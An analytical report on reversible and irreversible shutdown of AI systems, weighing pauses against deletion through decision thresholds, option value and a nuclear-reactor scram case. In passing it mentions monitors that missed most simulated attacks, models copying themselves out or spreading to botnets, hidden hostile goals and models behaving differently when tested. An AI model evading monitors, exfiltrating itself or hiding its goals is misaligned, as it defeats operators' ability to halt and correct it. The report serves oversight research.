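# Reversible and irreversible shutdown of AI systems

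## What it means for an AI shutdown to be reversible

An AI shutdown is any act that stops an artificial intelligence system from running. Some shutdowns leave the system intact, so its operator can restart it, while others destroy it. The phrase "kill switch" covers both, which has confused the debate. The Indian Express (2026) traces the recent interest in kill switches partly to a series of hacking incidents in which AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) behaved unexpectedly. By October 2026, American lawmakers wanted kill switches, but *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) described what a switch would shut off as "dangerously unclear".

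In this report, a halt is any act that stops an AI system from running, whether or not anyone can reverse it. A pause is a halt that leaves the system intact and that someone can decide to lift. Deletion destroys every known copy of the model, so nothing remains to restart. Sealing falls between a pause and deletion. The operator stores the halted model so that restarting it requires several independent parties to agree. An irreversible kill switch is a mechanism or legal power whose use results in deletion or an equally permanent loss. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, make a similar distinction in a legal argument about AI personhood. Their "off-switch" suspends a system and stores its weights and state, while their "kill-switch" destroys it.

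### The things an operator can stop

Whether an AI shutdown can be reversed depends on the model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run their own copy of the model. Training produces the weights, which are then stored in files that do nothing until a computer loads them. When a company sells access over the internet, customers send requests to the company's servers, and the weights stay there. The company can therefore cut off every customer without altering or deleting the weights, as Anthropic did in June 2026 when it withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within hours of a government order.

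An instance is one running copy of a model. However, *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) points out that a single process, running across several racks of computers and perhaps several data centres, can serve many users at the same time and so amount to many instances. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), drawing on the philosopher David Chalmers, separates the physical instance (a particular piece of hardware running the model for a while) from the virtual instance (the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware). This difference matters for shutdown. Closing one conversation leaves the server running, whereas switching off a server may interrupt many conversations, each of which can resume on another server if somebody saved the text.

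A deployed system also contains more than its model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) counts the weights as part of the model, but counts any database the model retrieves documents from as part of the surrounding system. An operator who keeps only the weights can restart the model but may not be able to restore the system its customers used.

Shutdown also involves the hardware and the services that other people have built on top of it. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, there is no single plug because the strongest systems run across many computers. Data centres also have backup systems designed to keep work going through an outage. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish stopping a component from stopping the process it is part of. If several instances feed their outputs into other automated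 programs, ending one instance stops the wider activity only if the remaining parts depend on it or someone can interrupt them too.

### From ending an instance to destroying the hardware

The table lists halts from the mildest to the most violent. Only the restart time for a single instance is based on a measurement. The other times are rough estimates based on what each restart involves.

| Halt | What remains | What a restart needs | Rough time |
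|---|---|---|---|
| Ending one instance | The weights, all other instances, and the conversation if somebody saved it | A free server and the weights | A minute or so for a small model, longer for a large one |
| Blocking one agent or customer account | The model and everyone else's access | A decision to restore access | Minutes after the decision |
| Pausing a service | Weights, software, hardware and stored data | A decision by whoever has authority to restart | Minutes to hours after the decision |
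| Retiring a model | Weights in storage, while the hardware serves newer models | A decision, spare hardware, and software that still runs the old model | Hours to weeks |
| Sealing the weights | Weights that no single party can use | Agreement among the independent parties, then hardware | Days to months, nearly all of it procedure |
| Deleting every copy of the weights | Training code, data, hardware and staff, unless those go too | A new training run, which yields a similar model | Months |
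| Destroying the hardware | Any weights stored elsewhere | Other chips | Hours if other chips are free, months or years if not |

*Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with about seven billion weights, took 74.3 seconds to start on a server that had the right software but had not served that model before. Loading the weights took only 6.9 seconds. Compiling software took 24.4 seconds, and most of the rest went on initialising the program that runs the model and working out how much memory it could use. The largest models need many machines and will take longer, but operators start models all the time. *InstantInfer* (2026) lists bursts of requests, crashes and changes to the weights among the reasons.

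Many products with alarming names are near the top of the table. Salesforce's MuleSoft has built an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets an operator halt a single request, session or agent, or a company's entire account. Axios reports that it works by blocking the credentials the agent needs for its task. This is a pause, because it does not change the model's weights.

Retirement is a pause that nobody expects to end. In Anthropic's *model deprecations*, a page of notices for customers, "retired" means that requests to the model fail. *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) says that Anthropic retires models because the cost of serving them grows roughly in line with the number on offer. The company describes keeping the weights as a low-cost step, and it has promised to keep those of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. A retired model may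 also remain available to some users. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that Anthropic retired the model on January 5, 2026 but went on offering it to paying subscribers.

The method in the last row may be among the least final for the model, despite appearing the most final. Burning down a data centre does not affect a copy of the weights in another building. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, discuss attacks on hardware as a last resort against a system that has spread across personal computers. Their candidates for further research include shutting down parts of the electrical grid and using electromagnetic pulse weapons to disable electronics over a wide area. They do not know whether any of these methods would work. Such methods would certainly shut down many other systems as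 well.

### Technical, economic and institutional irreversibility

A shutdown is technically irreversible when nothing remains that can be restarted. Deleting every copy of the weights has this result, as does losing the key to encrypted weights. If several parties each hold part of the key and too many of them lose their parts, the files still exist but nobody can ever read them.

Whether a shutdown is economically irreversible depends on the cost of replacing the model. A developer who has deleted a model but kept the training code and data can train again, and would probably get a model with much the same abilities. The cost may be trivial for a small research model, but the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress, would cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. Retraining also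 would not reproduce the same model, because training normally starts from random numbers and large runs across thousands of chips rarely repeat exactly. The replacement might do the old model's work well and still be useless to an investigator who wants to know why the old model misbehaved.

A shutdown is institutionally irreversible when the weights survive and hardware is available, but nobody is allowed to restart the model or nobody is willing to. OpenAI's GPT-4o came close to this twice. OpenAI retired it in August 2025 and quickly brought it back after a public outcry (Häggström, *On model weight preservation*). The company later shut it down for good despite a petition with more than 20,000 signatures, according to The Decoder. If OpenAI still has the weights, GPT-4o remains off because of a decision that could be reversed.

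Alexander and Simon hold that a suspension which becomes permanent is equivalent to deletion. That seems right for the system's users, and perhaps for the system, but not for someone designing a halting power. A later owner, court or government can change a rule that keeps a system suspended, but cannot recover weights that no longer exist anywhere. Institutional promises to preserve a model can also lapse. Anthropic guarantees its promise only for the company's lifetime.

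### Reversible switches and irreversible effects

Suppose that a hospital relies on an AI service to rank incoming brain scans by urgency. At noon, an authority pauses the underlying model because of suspicious behaviour in an unrelated use. It finds no danger and lifts the pause at six, with the model's weights unchanged. But a patient with a brain bleed has waited four hours in the queue, when the software would have put her first, and lifting the pause does not undo that delay.

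The switch in this story was fully reversible, but its effects were not, because the hospital depended on a service for which it had no substitute. Sienicki and Sienicki list medicine, finance, communications and logistics among the functions where this could happen. They add that an organisation this dependent on a system may have every legal and technical means of stopping it but be under strong practical pressure not to. Stopping is less disruptive when the organisation has independent fallback systems, staff who still know how to do the work, and a rehearsed changeover.

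It is hard to say how common the problem would be. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio says in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that suddenly losing a model could disrupt workflows overnight. Darren Guccione, who runs Keeper Security, expects smaller companies to suffer most because they tend to depend on the same few models. Both men work for security vendors, and neither gives figures. The disruption they describe is still plausible, because any outage can disrupt work in the same way.

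Halting a system also does not undo what it did before it stopped. If an agent has already sent money or published a stolen file, ending the agent prevents it from doing so again but does not reverse the transfer or the publication. So when an operator calls a halting power reversible, the claim applies only to the model. Whether the effects are reversible depends on who was relying on the system and what it had already done.

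### Deletions that turn out not to be final

Deletion has the opposite weakness. It may fail to be permanent.

Developers routinely copy a model's weights to serve customers from several data centres, guard against disk failure and make altered versions for particular uses. A company ordered to delete a model can delete only the copies it has a record of. It can prove that it has a model by running it, but it has no similar way to prove that no copy remains on a forgotten drive.

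Häggström worries that an outsider might steal a dangerous model's weights, or that the model might copy itself out, and he treats this as a reason not to keep them. But if the weights have already been stolen, deleting them removes only the copy under the developer's supervision and leaves the thief's. Barnett and colleagues consider it relatively straightforward to shut down a system that is still confined to data centres. Finding copies on consumer machines or on a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) could be effectively impossible.

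Complete deletion is final, at best, for one particular model, because the same code and data, or a competitor's, can produce another with the same dangerous ability. In June 2026 the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai released models within days of each other that anyone could download. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* calls them comparable to Anthropic's Mythos, while granting that nothing yet proves parity. Deleting Mythos would not have affected them. Eliminating a capability also requires acting against the code, the data, the chips and the competitors, which is a much larger undertaking than a kill switch.

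### Instances, models and two kinds of error

Permanently ending a single instance is routine. Alexander and Simon describe billions of short-lived instances of language models appearing and disappearing on separate servers. When a conversation closes and nobody keeps the record, that instance will never run again, but the model's weights are unchanged.

*Model Weight Preservation is not enough* argues that if AI systems might be conscious, keeping the weights does little for a particular instance, and developers should preserve conversation histories as well. Robots could be a harder case. Alexander and Simon mention robots whose own hardware holds their long-term memory, does all their thinking and allows no backup. Destroying one would lose something that no stored file could replace. Current language models do not depend on particular hardware in this way, and the dispute over irreversible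 shutdown is about the model.

Operators can halt a system that is not dangerous (a false activation) or fail to halt one that is (a missed activation). OpenAI's emergency procedure, as Axios describes it, accepts some risk of false activation because staff must pause the activity after an automated monitor raises an alert, unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Missed activations often begin when a monitor raises no alert. Anthropic tested its own monitoring with 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks all ten times and caught only eight all ten times.

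A mistaken pause can be reversed by turning the model back on, although the effects of the outage remain, while a mistaken deletion is permanent. However, a paused model still exists, so a thief or a careless future operator might one day run it. The question is whether that danger can ever justify giving someone the power to destroy a model that they could pause instead.

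## How reversibility changes the cost of a mistaken shutdown

An operator who receives an alarm about an AI system usually has to act before knowing whether the system is dangerous. The operator risks a false activation by halting it and a missed one by leaving it running. Doctors face a similar choice when they are unsure whether a patient has a disease. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* explains that they may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want near certainty before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion. Chemotherapy badly harms a patient who turns out not to have cancer. Deletion is similarly harmful if the AI system turns out to be safe, whereas a pause, like a course of malaria tablets, does less harm.

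### The activation threshold

A little algebra makes the comparison exact. Let p be the probability that a system is dangerous. Let C be the cost of halting it if it is safe, which includes lost work, lost customers and, for a deletion, the lost model. Let H be the harm that a halt prevents if the system is dangerous. A halt then has an expected benefit of pH and an expected cost of (1 − p)C, so halting is better when pH is larger than (1 − p)C. Solving for p gives the activation threshold, the probability of danger above which the operator should halt:

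p* = C / (C + H)

In *The threshold model revisited* (2018), Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues derive the same formula for medical treatment from a model that two doctors, Pauker and Kassirer, introduced in 1975. A treatment's benefit is the difference it makes to a patient who has the disease, and its harm is the difference it makes to a patient who does not. Only the ratio between the two matters, so the operator can measure them in dollars, lives or any other unit, as long as both use the same one.

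Suppose halting a dangerous system prevents 1,000 units of harm. If pausing a safe system causes 1 unit of harm, a pause is justified when the probability that the system is dangerous exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. If deleting a safe system causes 100 units, deletion is justified only when that probability exceeds 100/1,100, or about 9.1%. The operator should therefore pause on a suspicion far too weak to justify deletion. OpenAI's rule of pausing unless staff quickly identify a false alarm makes sense by this reasoning, because an unnecessary pause does little harm compared with the harm a necessary one prevents.

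The values of C and H are partly a matter of judgement, so two people who agree on all the evidence about a system can still disagree about halting it. Djulbegovic and colleagues multiply the harm of treatment by a number that represents how much the patient minds it compared with the disease. An operator might similarly count each unit of its own losses as heavily as ten units of harm to strangers. In the illustrative case, that would raise the threshold for a pause from 0.1% to 1% and the threshold for deletion from 9.1% to 50%.

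Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same uncertainty twice. In one of their examples, a patient has had a blood clot and may have another. If the doctor defines the disease as having another clot, the probability of disease already includes the chance of a clot, so the doctor should not reduce the harm to account for it again. The same mistake is easy to make with AI. Suppose that one in ten systems with hidden hostile goals would cause a disaster that does 10,000 units of harm. H is then 1,000 if p is the probability of hostile goals, but 10,000 if p is the probability of a disaster. Someone who combines the probability of a disaster with the smaller H discounts the danger twice and will halt systems too rarely.

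### How much an alarm adds

The formula needs a probability of danger, which is easy to overestimate after an alarm. Suppose, again for illustration, that a monitor checks a system every day and that danger arises on 1 day in 10,000. The monitor raises an alarm on 99% of dangerous days (its sensitivity) and on 0.1% of safe days. Only about 9% of its alarms would occur on dangerous days, although these rates make it seem that nearly all of them would.

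Most of the monitor's alarms would be false. In ten million days of monitoring, 1,000 would be dangerous, and the monitor would raise an alarm on 990 of them. It would also raise an alarm on 9,999 of the 9,999,000 safe days. Only 990 of the 10,989 alarms would be genuine, so the chance of danger given an alarm is about 9.0%. Dangerous days are so rare that even a 0.1% error rate on safe days produces about ten times as many false alarms as genuine ones.

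A 9.0% chance is about 90 times the threshold for a pause but slightly below the 9.1% needed for deletion. If the monitor's false-alarm rate were 0.09% instead of 0.1%, an alarm would mean a 9.9% chance of danger, and by the formula, deletion would be better than doing nothing. Nobody could measure the rates that precisely. At 1 dangerous day in 10,000, an operator would wait 27 years on average to observe one, so any estimate of the monitor's sensitivity would have to come from simulations. Half of Anthropic's simulated attacks escaped its monitoring every time, which suggests that a sensitivity of 99% is generous. At 50%, an alarm would mean a 4.8% chance of danger, still far above the threshold for a pause but well below the one for deletion.

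A test is useful for a decision only if its result can move the probability across the relevant threshold, according to a National Academies account of medical testing. In its example, the probability of disease is 98% after an abnormal exercise test and 76% after a normal one. Many doctors would treat the patient either way, so the test would not change their decision. In the illustrative case, the monitor is very useful for deciding when to pause, because the chance of danger is about one in a million without an alarm and 9.0% with one, and the threshold for pausing is 0.1%. But both probabilities are below the threshold for deletion, so an operator could not use this monitor alone to decide when to delete.

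### Comparing deletion with a pause

The calculation so far compares deletion only with leaving the system running, which unfairly favors deletion. An operator who can delete a model can nearly always pause it instead, and should ask what deletion would add beyond a pause.

Suppose a pause prevents a share e of the harm and the rest still happens, perhaps because a thief takes the stored weights or someone restarts the system too early. Assume for now that deletion prevents all of the harm. If the system is dangerous, deletion prevents (1 − e)H more harm than a pause. If the system is safe, deletion loses 100 units and a pause loses 1, so deletion loses 99 more. Deletion is better only when p(1 − e)H is larger than 99(1 − p). With H still at 1,000, this gives the following thresholds.

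| Share of the harm a pause prevents | Probability of danger above which deletion is better than a pause |
|---|---|
| 50% | 17% |
| 90% | 50% |
| 99% | 91% |
| 99.9% | 99% |
| 100% | Deletion is never better |

The operator in the illustrative case, who has seen one alarm and faces a 9.0% chance of danger, should therefore pause even if a pause would prevent only half of the harm, so the near tie between deletion and inaction no longer matters.

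The table shows how much the argument depends on the reliability of a pause. If a pause prevents 90% of the harm, the operator should delete the system once it is more likely than not to be dangerous. If a pause prevents 99%, the operator should do so only when more than 90% certain of the danger. Anyone defending irreversible shutdown has to show either that pauses fail often or that evidence of danger can be very strong.

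Even these thresholds are too favorable to deletion, because they assume it works perfectly. If unknown copies of the weights survive, or a competitor soon builds a similar model, deletion, like a pause, prevents only part of the harm. If deletion prevents 95% of the harm and a pause prevents 90%, the threshold rises from 50% to 66%. If a thief already has the weights, deletion may prevent no more harm than a pause does.

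If a pause prevents 90% of the harm, the operator should leave the system running when the probability of danger is below about 0.1%, pause it between 0.1% and 50%, and delete it only above 50%. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) describes a similar approach in medicine. Doctors should withhold treatment below a "testing" threshold, treat immediately above a higher "test-treatment" threshold, and order a test in between, as an operator can do during a pause.

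### Two weeks to investigate

If the danger comes from the model itself, pausing it for two weeks and then restarting it unchanged only postpones the harm. The benefit of a pause depends on someone using the time to learn whether the system is dangerous and, if possible, to fix it.

Suppose that investigators spend two weeks testing the paused model in isolation and reach the right verdict 95% of the time, whether the model is dangerous or safe. Given the alarm, the probability that the model is dangerous starts at 9.0%. If they conclude that it is dangerous, the probability rises to about 65%. If they conclude that it is safe, the probability falls to about 0.5%.

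Whether a verdict of danger justifies deleting a model depends on how much of the harm a pause would prevent. Suppose a model judged dangerous has a 65% chance of being dangerous. If a pause prevents 90% of the harm, the threshold for deletion is 50%, and the operator should delete the model. If a pause prevents 99%, the threshold is 91%, and the operator should keep the model paused and continue investigating. The chance is only 65% because most systems investigated after an alarm are safe, and investigators wrongly call 5% of those dangerous. Of every 1,000 systems they investigate, they would call 131 dangerous, and 45 of those would be safe.

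After a clean result, the chance of danger is still 0.5%, about five times the threshold for a short pause, so a second two-week check is justified. If the second check is equally accurate and also clean, the probability falls to about 0.03%, and the operator can restart the system.

These figures assume that the two checks make their errors independently, an assumption that matters even more for alarms. If two independent monitors of the kind described above both raised an alarm, the probability of danger would rise to just under 99%. That would justify deletion if a pause prevented 99% of the harm, but not quite if it prevented 99.9%. However, two monitors that use the same logs, or that the same company trained on the same examples, are likely to raise false alarms about the same harmless behaviour. In the extreme case, the second alarm adds no information and the probability stays at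 9.0%. An authority considering deletion needs a different kind of evidence, such as a test on the model itself, more than it needs further alarms.

### Option value

Economists call the benefit of waiting for such evidence option value, which is the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known. Arrow and Fisher (1974) introduced the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* for decisions such as whether to build on unspoiled land, and the economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Arrow and Fisher called it "quasi-option value", which the OECD defines as the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

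Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a simple version. A planner can develop a piece of land now or preserve it and decide again later, when the benefits of each use are clearer. Development now fixes the later choice as well. A planner who expects to learn nothing would estimate the average benefit of each use and pick the larger. A planner who waits can find out the actual benefits and pick the larger then. Option value is the difference:

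Option value = the expected benefit of choosing after learning − the benefit of the best choice without learning

This difference cannot be negative, because a planner who has learned something can always ignore it and make the original choice. It is zero if nothing the planner could learn would change the decision. It does not depend on the planner disliking risk.

The illustrative shutdown works the same way. Suppose the operator must either delete the model after the alarm or leave it running, with no chance to reconsider. Leaving it running has an expected loss of 90.1 units (a 9.0% chance of losing 1,000), slightly less than the expected loss of 91.0 units from deleting it (a 91.0% chance of losing 100).

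Suppose the operator waits two weeks for the investigators, then deletes the model if they call it dangerous and restarts it if they call it safe. The 4.5% chance of deleting a safe model adds 4.5 units to the expected loss, and the 0.45% chance of restarting a dangerous one adds another 4.5. The expected loss falls to about 9 units, so the two-week wait has an option value of about 81. The pause itself adds about 1 unit of loss. Even if a tenth of any harm got through during the pause, that would add only 9 more, and waiting would still be better by about 70 units.

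Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck reached a similar conclusion about business investment in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In Fisher's summary of their model, a firm can build a factory whose product will either rise or fall in price next year. Building now may be profitable on average, but a firm that waits can build if the price rises and keep its money if the price falls. Waiting has value because the firm learns the new price while it can still decide whether to build. The opportunity to invest resembles a financial option, a right to buy something later at a fixed price, and building the factory uses up that option. Fisher shows that this model and the environmental one are formally equivalent.

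Both models imply that a person should be willing to accept some loss in exchange for delay. *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, a 2018 paper by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, describes this as paying a premium to freeze the status quo while new information arrives. For an operator with a suspect AI system, the premium is whatever the operator loses by pausing it.

Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, applies these theories to the actions of AI systems, not to their shutdown. Li's examples include committing a patient to chemotherapy and making a $500 million trade. Li argues that when a mistake has unlimited and unrecoverable losses, trying to maximise expected value is the wrong approach altogether, because it leads to committing too early. That goes further than the economics does. In Fisher's version of the model, the planner maximises expected benefits throughout, and the operator described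 above minimises an expected loss. Li is right to warn against making the calculation only once, as though the decision had to be final today.

### When learning does not favour waiting

Option value is a sound reason for caution when the choice is simply between deleting a model and keeping it, though economists have found limits to it in other cases. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, considers someone who can take an irreversible step now or keep the choice for later. If waiting is best when little further information is coming, it is still best when more is coming. The prospect of better information can therefore turn a decision to delete into a decision to wait, but never the reverse.

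The result is less clear when the question is how much to commit. In one of Epstein's models, people decide how much of their wealth to spend before learning what the future holds. Expecting to learn sooner does not always make them spend less, even though spending is irreversible. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) studied a product whose use may cause damage later. They found that expecting scientific progress leads people to cut their use early only if their prudence is more than twice their aversion to risk. Prudence here measures how strongly uncertainty about the future makes someone hold back now. People who expect to know more later can expect to manage the damage better, which can make them less careful now.

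Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, reply that the usual preference for flexibility survives in most of these cases. They argue that the conditions in the earlier papers are sufficient for the effect but not necessary. They consider the real exceptions somewhat special and probably unimportant in practice. The version published five years later, *The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking*, still includes one exception, which arises when people are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

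This dispute matters more to organisations that depend on AI than to anyone deciding whether to delete a model. For example, a hospital may have to decide how many radiologists to replace with a system whose safety is uncertain. Dismissing staff is partly irreversible, and the hospital can dismiss some without dismissing all. If its managers expect a reliable safety test next year, they cannot be certain from the theory whether to dismiss fewer people this year.

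Another limit is that Arrow and Fisher, according to Hanemann's *Quasi-Option Value* (1985), assumed that information would arrive over time whatever the planner decided. That is often false of an AI system. After deletion, investigators still have the logs and earlier test results, but they cannot ask the model anything new. During a pause, they can run it in isolation and repeat the incident under different conditions. Leaving the system in service would show its most realistic behaviour, since a model may behave differently in a test, but it would also expose the public to the danger. The operator therefore has another reason to prefer a pause to deletion, and a reason to leave a system running when the suspicion is weak and only normal use could resolve it.

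Epstein's simple model also assumes that waiting keeps the choice open, since someone who preserves the land today can still develop it tomorrow. But waiting can also remove an option, because if a dangerous AI system's weights leak during a pause, the operator can no longer delete every copy. This is why the share of harm that a pause prevents matters so much, and why the option-value argument cannot rule out deletion by itself.

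### Irreversible harm on both sides

A serious objection to keeping options open is that the harm from a dangerous AI system may also be irreversible. Deaths from an attack on a power grid are permanent, and nobody can retract a published recipe for a pathogen. Anyone who favors reversible shutdown therefore needs to explain why the permanence of deletion should weigh more than the permanence of a disaster.

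*Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) contrasts two responses to uncertainty, "wait and learn" and "act, then learn". Some greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries, so the damage could become impossible to reverse if emissions cuts are postponed until research shows how bad climate change will be, as some people wanted. Acting early might preserve more choices than it removes. Costs can also be irreversible. The OECD gives the example of money spent on equipment with only one use, such as a fishing fleet.

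"Act, then learn" is a good argument for quickly halting a suspect AI system, but a much weaker one for deleting it, because a pause is also an action and allows learning afterwards. Precaution against permanent harm favours deletion only to the extent that a pause may fail.

The philosopher Hans Jonas made the best-known case for giving disasters extra weight. He wanted an ethics for an age in which technology had global and irreversible effects. Franzini Tibaldeo (2015), in *The Heuristics of Fear*, explains that Jonas gave priority to "the Bad over the Good Prognosis" because the survival of humanity was at stake. Jonas reasoned that responsibility can exist only while there are people to bear it, so preserving humanity comes before every other duty. He also thought that fear could teach people what they valued, since they recognise what they don't want sooner than what they want.

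This is a reason to make H very large in the formula. Suppose that the possible harm is 1,000,000 units instead of 1,000, while the costs of pausing and deleting a safe system stay the same. If a pause prevents 90% of the harm, the threshold for deletion falls from 50% to about 0.1%. After the alarm, with a 9.0% chance of danger, the operator should delete the model immediately unless a pause would prevent more than 99.9% of the harm. The option value lost through deletion is tiny compared with even a small chance of losing everything. Anyone who believes that the stakes are this high and that a pause would fail to prevent some of the harm has a good argument for deletion.

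But the same numbers also imply that the operator should pause the system every day, which hardly anyone would accept. With 1,000,000 units at stake, the threshold for a pause is about one in a million, and the chance of danger is slightly higher than that even on a day when the monitor raises no alarm. Sunstein made this complaint about precaution in general. He argued that because there are risks on all sides, a person who tries to guard against every one of them would have to forbid every possible step, "including no step at all".

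Never running such a system may be the right conclusion for some systems. However, destroying a safe system can also do great harm if it was protecting people, for example by finding security flaws before attackers did. If an unsafe system could do 1,000,000 units of harm and deleting a safe one would do 100,000, the probability threshold for choosing deletion over inaction returns to 9.1%. When either choice could lead to catastrophe, fear of catastrophe cannot settle the question, and somebody still has to estimate the two probabilities.

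Sunstein's essay also identifies losses that are hard to fit into a calculation, such as the extinction of a species, which is permanent and different in kind from losing money. In Sunstein's account, such a loss is not infinitely bad, but reducing it to a price misses something. The same may be true of a human death, so these examples use a single unit only for convenience. The unit is useful for comparing a pause with deletion when both would prevent the same deaths, but much less useful for deciding how many jobs are worth a life.

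A review in the Claremont Review of Books quotes Jonas as saying that people prophesy doom to avert it, so it would be unjust to mock them when things turn out well. A successful halt likewise looks much the same as an unnecessary one, because no disaster follows either. An operator who has paused the model can test it to find out whether the halt was needed, but one who has deleted it may never know, and so has less evidence for judging the next alarm.

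### Pauses that nobody lifts

The case for pausing has been that a pause does little harm, which assumes that the pause ends. Sunstein observes that delaying an oil project for five years is also an irreversible loss, because nobody will have the oil when they otherwise would have. Similarly, each day an AI system stays paused, people permanently lose the use they would have made of it that day.

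Suppose that pausing a safe system costs 1 unit every two weeks until the total reaches 100 units, the cost of deletion, after 200 weeks (just under four years). Suppose also that a pause of any length prevents 90% of a possible harm of 1,000 units. The table shows when a pause of each length is the best choice.

| Total length of the pause | Cost if the system is safe | A pause is better than running the system above | Deletion is better than a pause above |
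|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 1 | 0.1% | 50% |
| One year | 26 | 2.8% | 43% |
| Two years | 52 | 5.5% | 32% |
| Three years | 78 | 8.0% | 18% |
| 180 weeks | 90 | 9.1% | 9.1% |

As a pause gets longer, the range of probabilities in which pausing is best shrinks from both ends, because a longer pause needs stronger evidence to justify it and has less of an advantage over deletion. At 180 weeks, about three and a half years, no such range remains. Beyond that length, the operator in this example should delete the model if the chance of danger is above 9.1% and restart it if the chance is lower. Permanently pausing a safe system loses as much value as deleting it, and it leaves the weights where someone could steal them.

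That conclusion is slightly too simple because it depends on knowing the length of the pause in advance. The model might pass a new safety test after two years, or a new government might review the case. Researchers may also find the stored weights useful even if the model never returns to service. Each of these possibilities makes keeping the weights more worthwhile than the table suggests, but they all depend on someone being able and willing to return to the question.

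An operator deciding whether to continue a pause should count only the costs and risks still to come, because ending the pause won't recover money already lost. These costs and risks can change over time. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* notes that a doctor's treatment threshold similarly shifts as the patient gets better or worse. The weekly cost of a pause may rise as customers run out of substitutes, or fall once they have moved to another model. If months have passed without anyone reviewing the pause, it is reasonable to expect that many more will, which raises its expected cost and the evidence needed to continue it.

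Before ordering a pause, an authority should therefore estimate how long it will last. In this example, a 1% suspicion justifies a pause of up to about 18 weeks. An indefinite pause is justified only at a probability of about 10% from the first day, roughly the same as for deletion if the only alternative were to leave the system running.

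## How operators use stops they can and cannot undo

By the arithmetic above, an operator should pause an AI system on fairly weak evidence and delete it only on strong evidence, if at all. People under pressure may not behave that way, and AI's history of emergency shutdowns is too short to show whether they do, but nuclear power's is much longer. The crew of a boiling-water reactor, a common American type, can use either an emergency stop that they can undo within minutes or one that is expensive to undo.

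### Two ways to stop a reactor

Engineers call the easily undone stop a scram. It rapidly pushes control rods into the reactor, where they absorb the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. *Summary of the AEOD Analysis and Evaluation of Browns Ferry Unit 3* (Lanik, 1981) describes how this works at the Alabama plant. Valves let high-pressure water in below the piston that drives each rod, and other valves let the water above the piston escape into a set of empty pipes. The rods are normally 90% of the way in within three seconds. To undo the scram, the operators reset it, which closes the valves and lets the pipes drain. They can later withdraw the rods.

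Sensors scram a reactor without waiting for an operator to decide when, for example, its water level drops or its turbine shuts off. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) report *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Anticipated Transient Without Scram Rule* (2003) found that the average American reactor scrammed automatically about four times in 1983 but about once every two years from 1997. Probably few of those scrams prevented an accident. The NRC had urged plants to reduce the number because each time a reactor needs to scram, the scram could fail. Needing a stop too often therefore adds risk, even if the stop is easy to undo.

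If the rods do not go in, the operators can pump in a boron solution, which also absorbs neutrons. They must remove the boron before the reactor can run again, which takes time and money. But the boron doesn't destroy the reactor, so using it is only a rough analogy for deleting an AI model. Pumping in seawater is a closer analogy, because it can leave a reactor unusable.

### The failed scram at Browns Ferry

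On June 28, 1980, operators at Browns Ferry Unit 3 were shutting the reactor down to repair a leak. As a routine step, they scrammed it from about a third of full power, which should have quickly inserted all 185 control rods. The rods on the west side went in, but 76 rods, all on the east side, stopped partway. Water had collected in east-side pipes that should have been empty, so the water that the rods' pistons had to push out had nowhere to go. Investigators never established how water got into the pipes.

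The crew reset the scram, let the pipes drain for 94 seconds and tried again, but 59 rods stayed partly out. A third scram, after another 53 seconds of draining, left 47 partly out. A fourth, after 160 seconds of draining, put every rod in, 14 minutes after the first scram. The crew could repeat the scram only because it was reversible. Lanik explains that leakage fills the pipes within about two minutes of a scram, which leaves no room for another attempt until someone resets the first.

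The crew did not inject boron. The inspection report, NRC (1980), suggests that this was because they had time to retry a gentler stop, which worked, rather than because they were reluctant to use an expensive one. The instruments indicated that the first scram had ended the chain reaction in the reactor as a whole, although it may have continued in places. The fuel on the east side was producing less than 1% of its full-power heat. The inspectors concluded that the situation had not required drastic action and called the crew's response "most satisfactory".

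The procedures at other plants are better evidence of caution about boron. Five days after the failure, in *Bulletin 80-17* (1980), the NRC told plants to inject boron if many rods stayed out and the crew could not maintain the reactor's water level or keep a cooling pool below its temperature limit. Until then, crews were to keep trying to insert the rods. But in a supplement two weeks later, NRC staff worried that boron might come too late, because an operator might not have the key that starts the pumps or might need a supervisor's approval. The NRC ordered plants to keep the key close at hand and to specify when an operator could inject boron without asking. At Browns Ferry, by contrast, the crew had carried out four scrams in 14 minutes.

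### Leaving boron to human judgement

In 1984 the NRC issued a rule on failed scrams, *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events*. It required every boiling-water reactor to have a second, independent system for triggering the control rods, pumps that shut off automatically to reduce power, and a way to inject boron. The boron injection had to be automatic only at plants that received their construction permits after July 26, 1984, or that already had the feature, so at other plants a person could still decide whether to inject it.

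That exemption may have been due to the cost of refitting old reactors as well as any fear of an unnecessary injection, since the NRC staff described automatic injection as cost-effective for future reactors.

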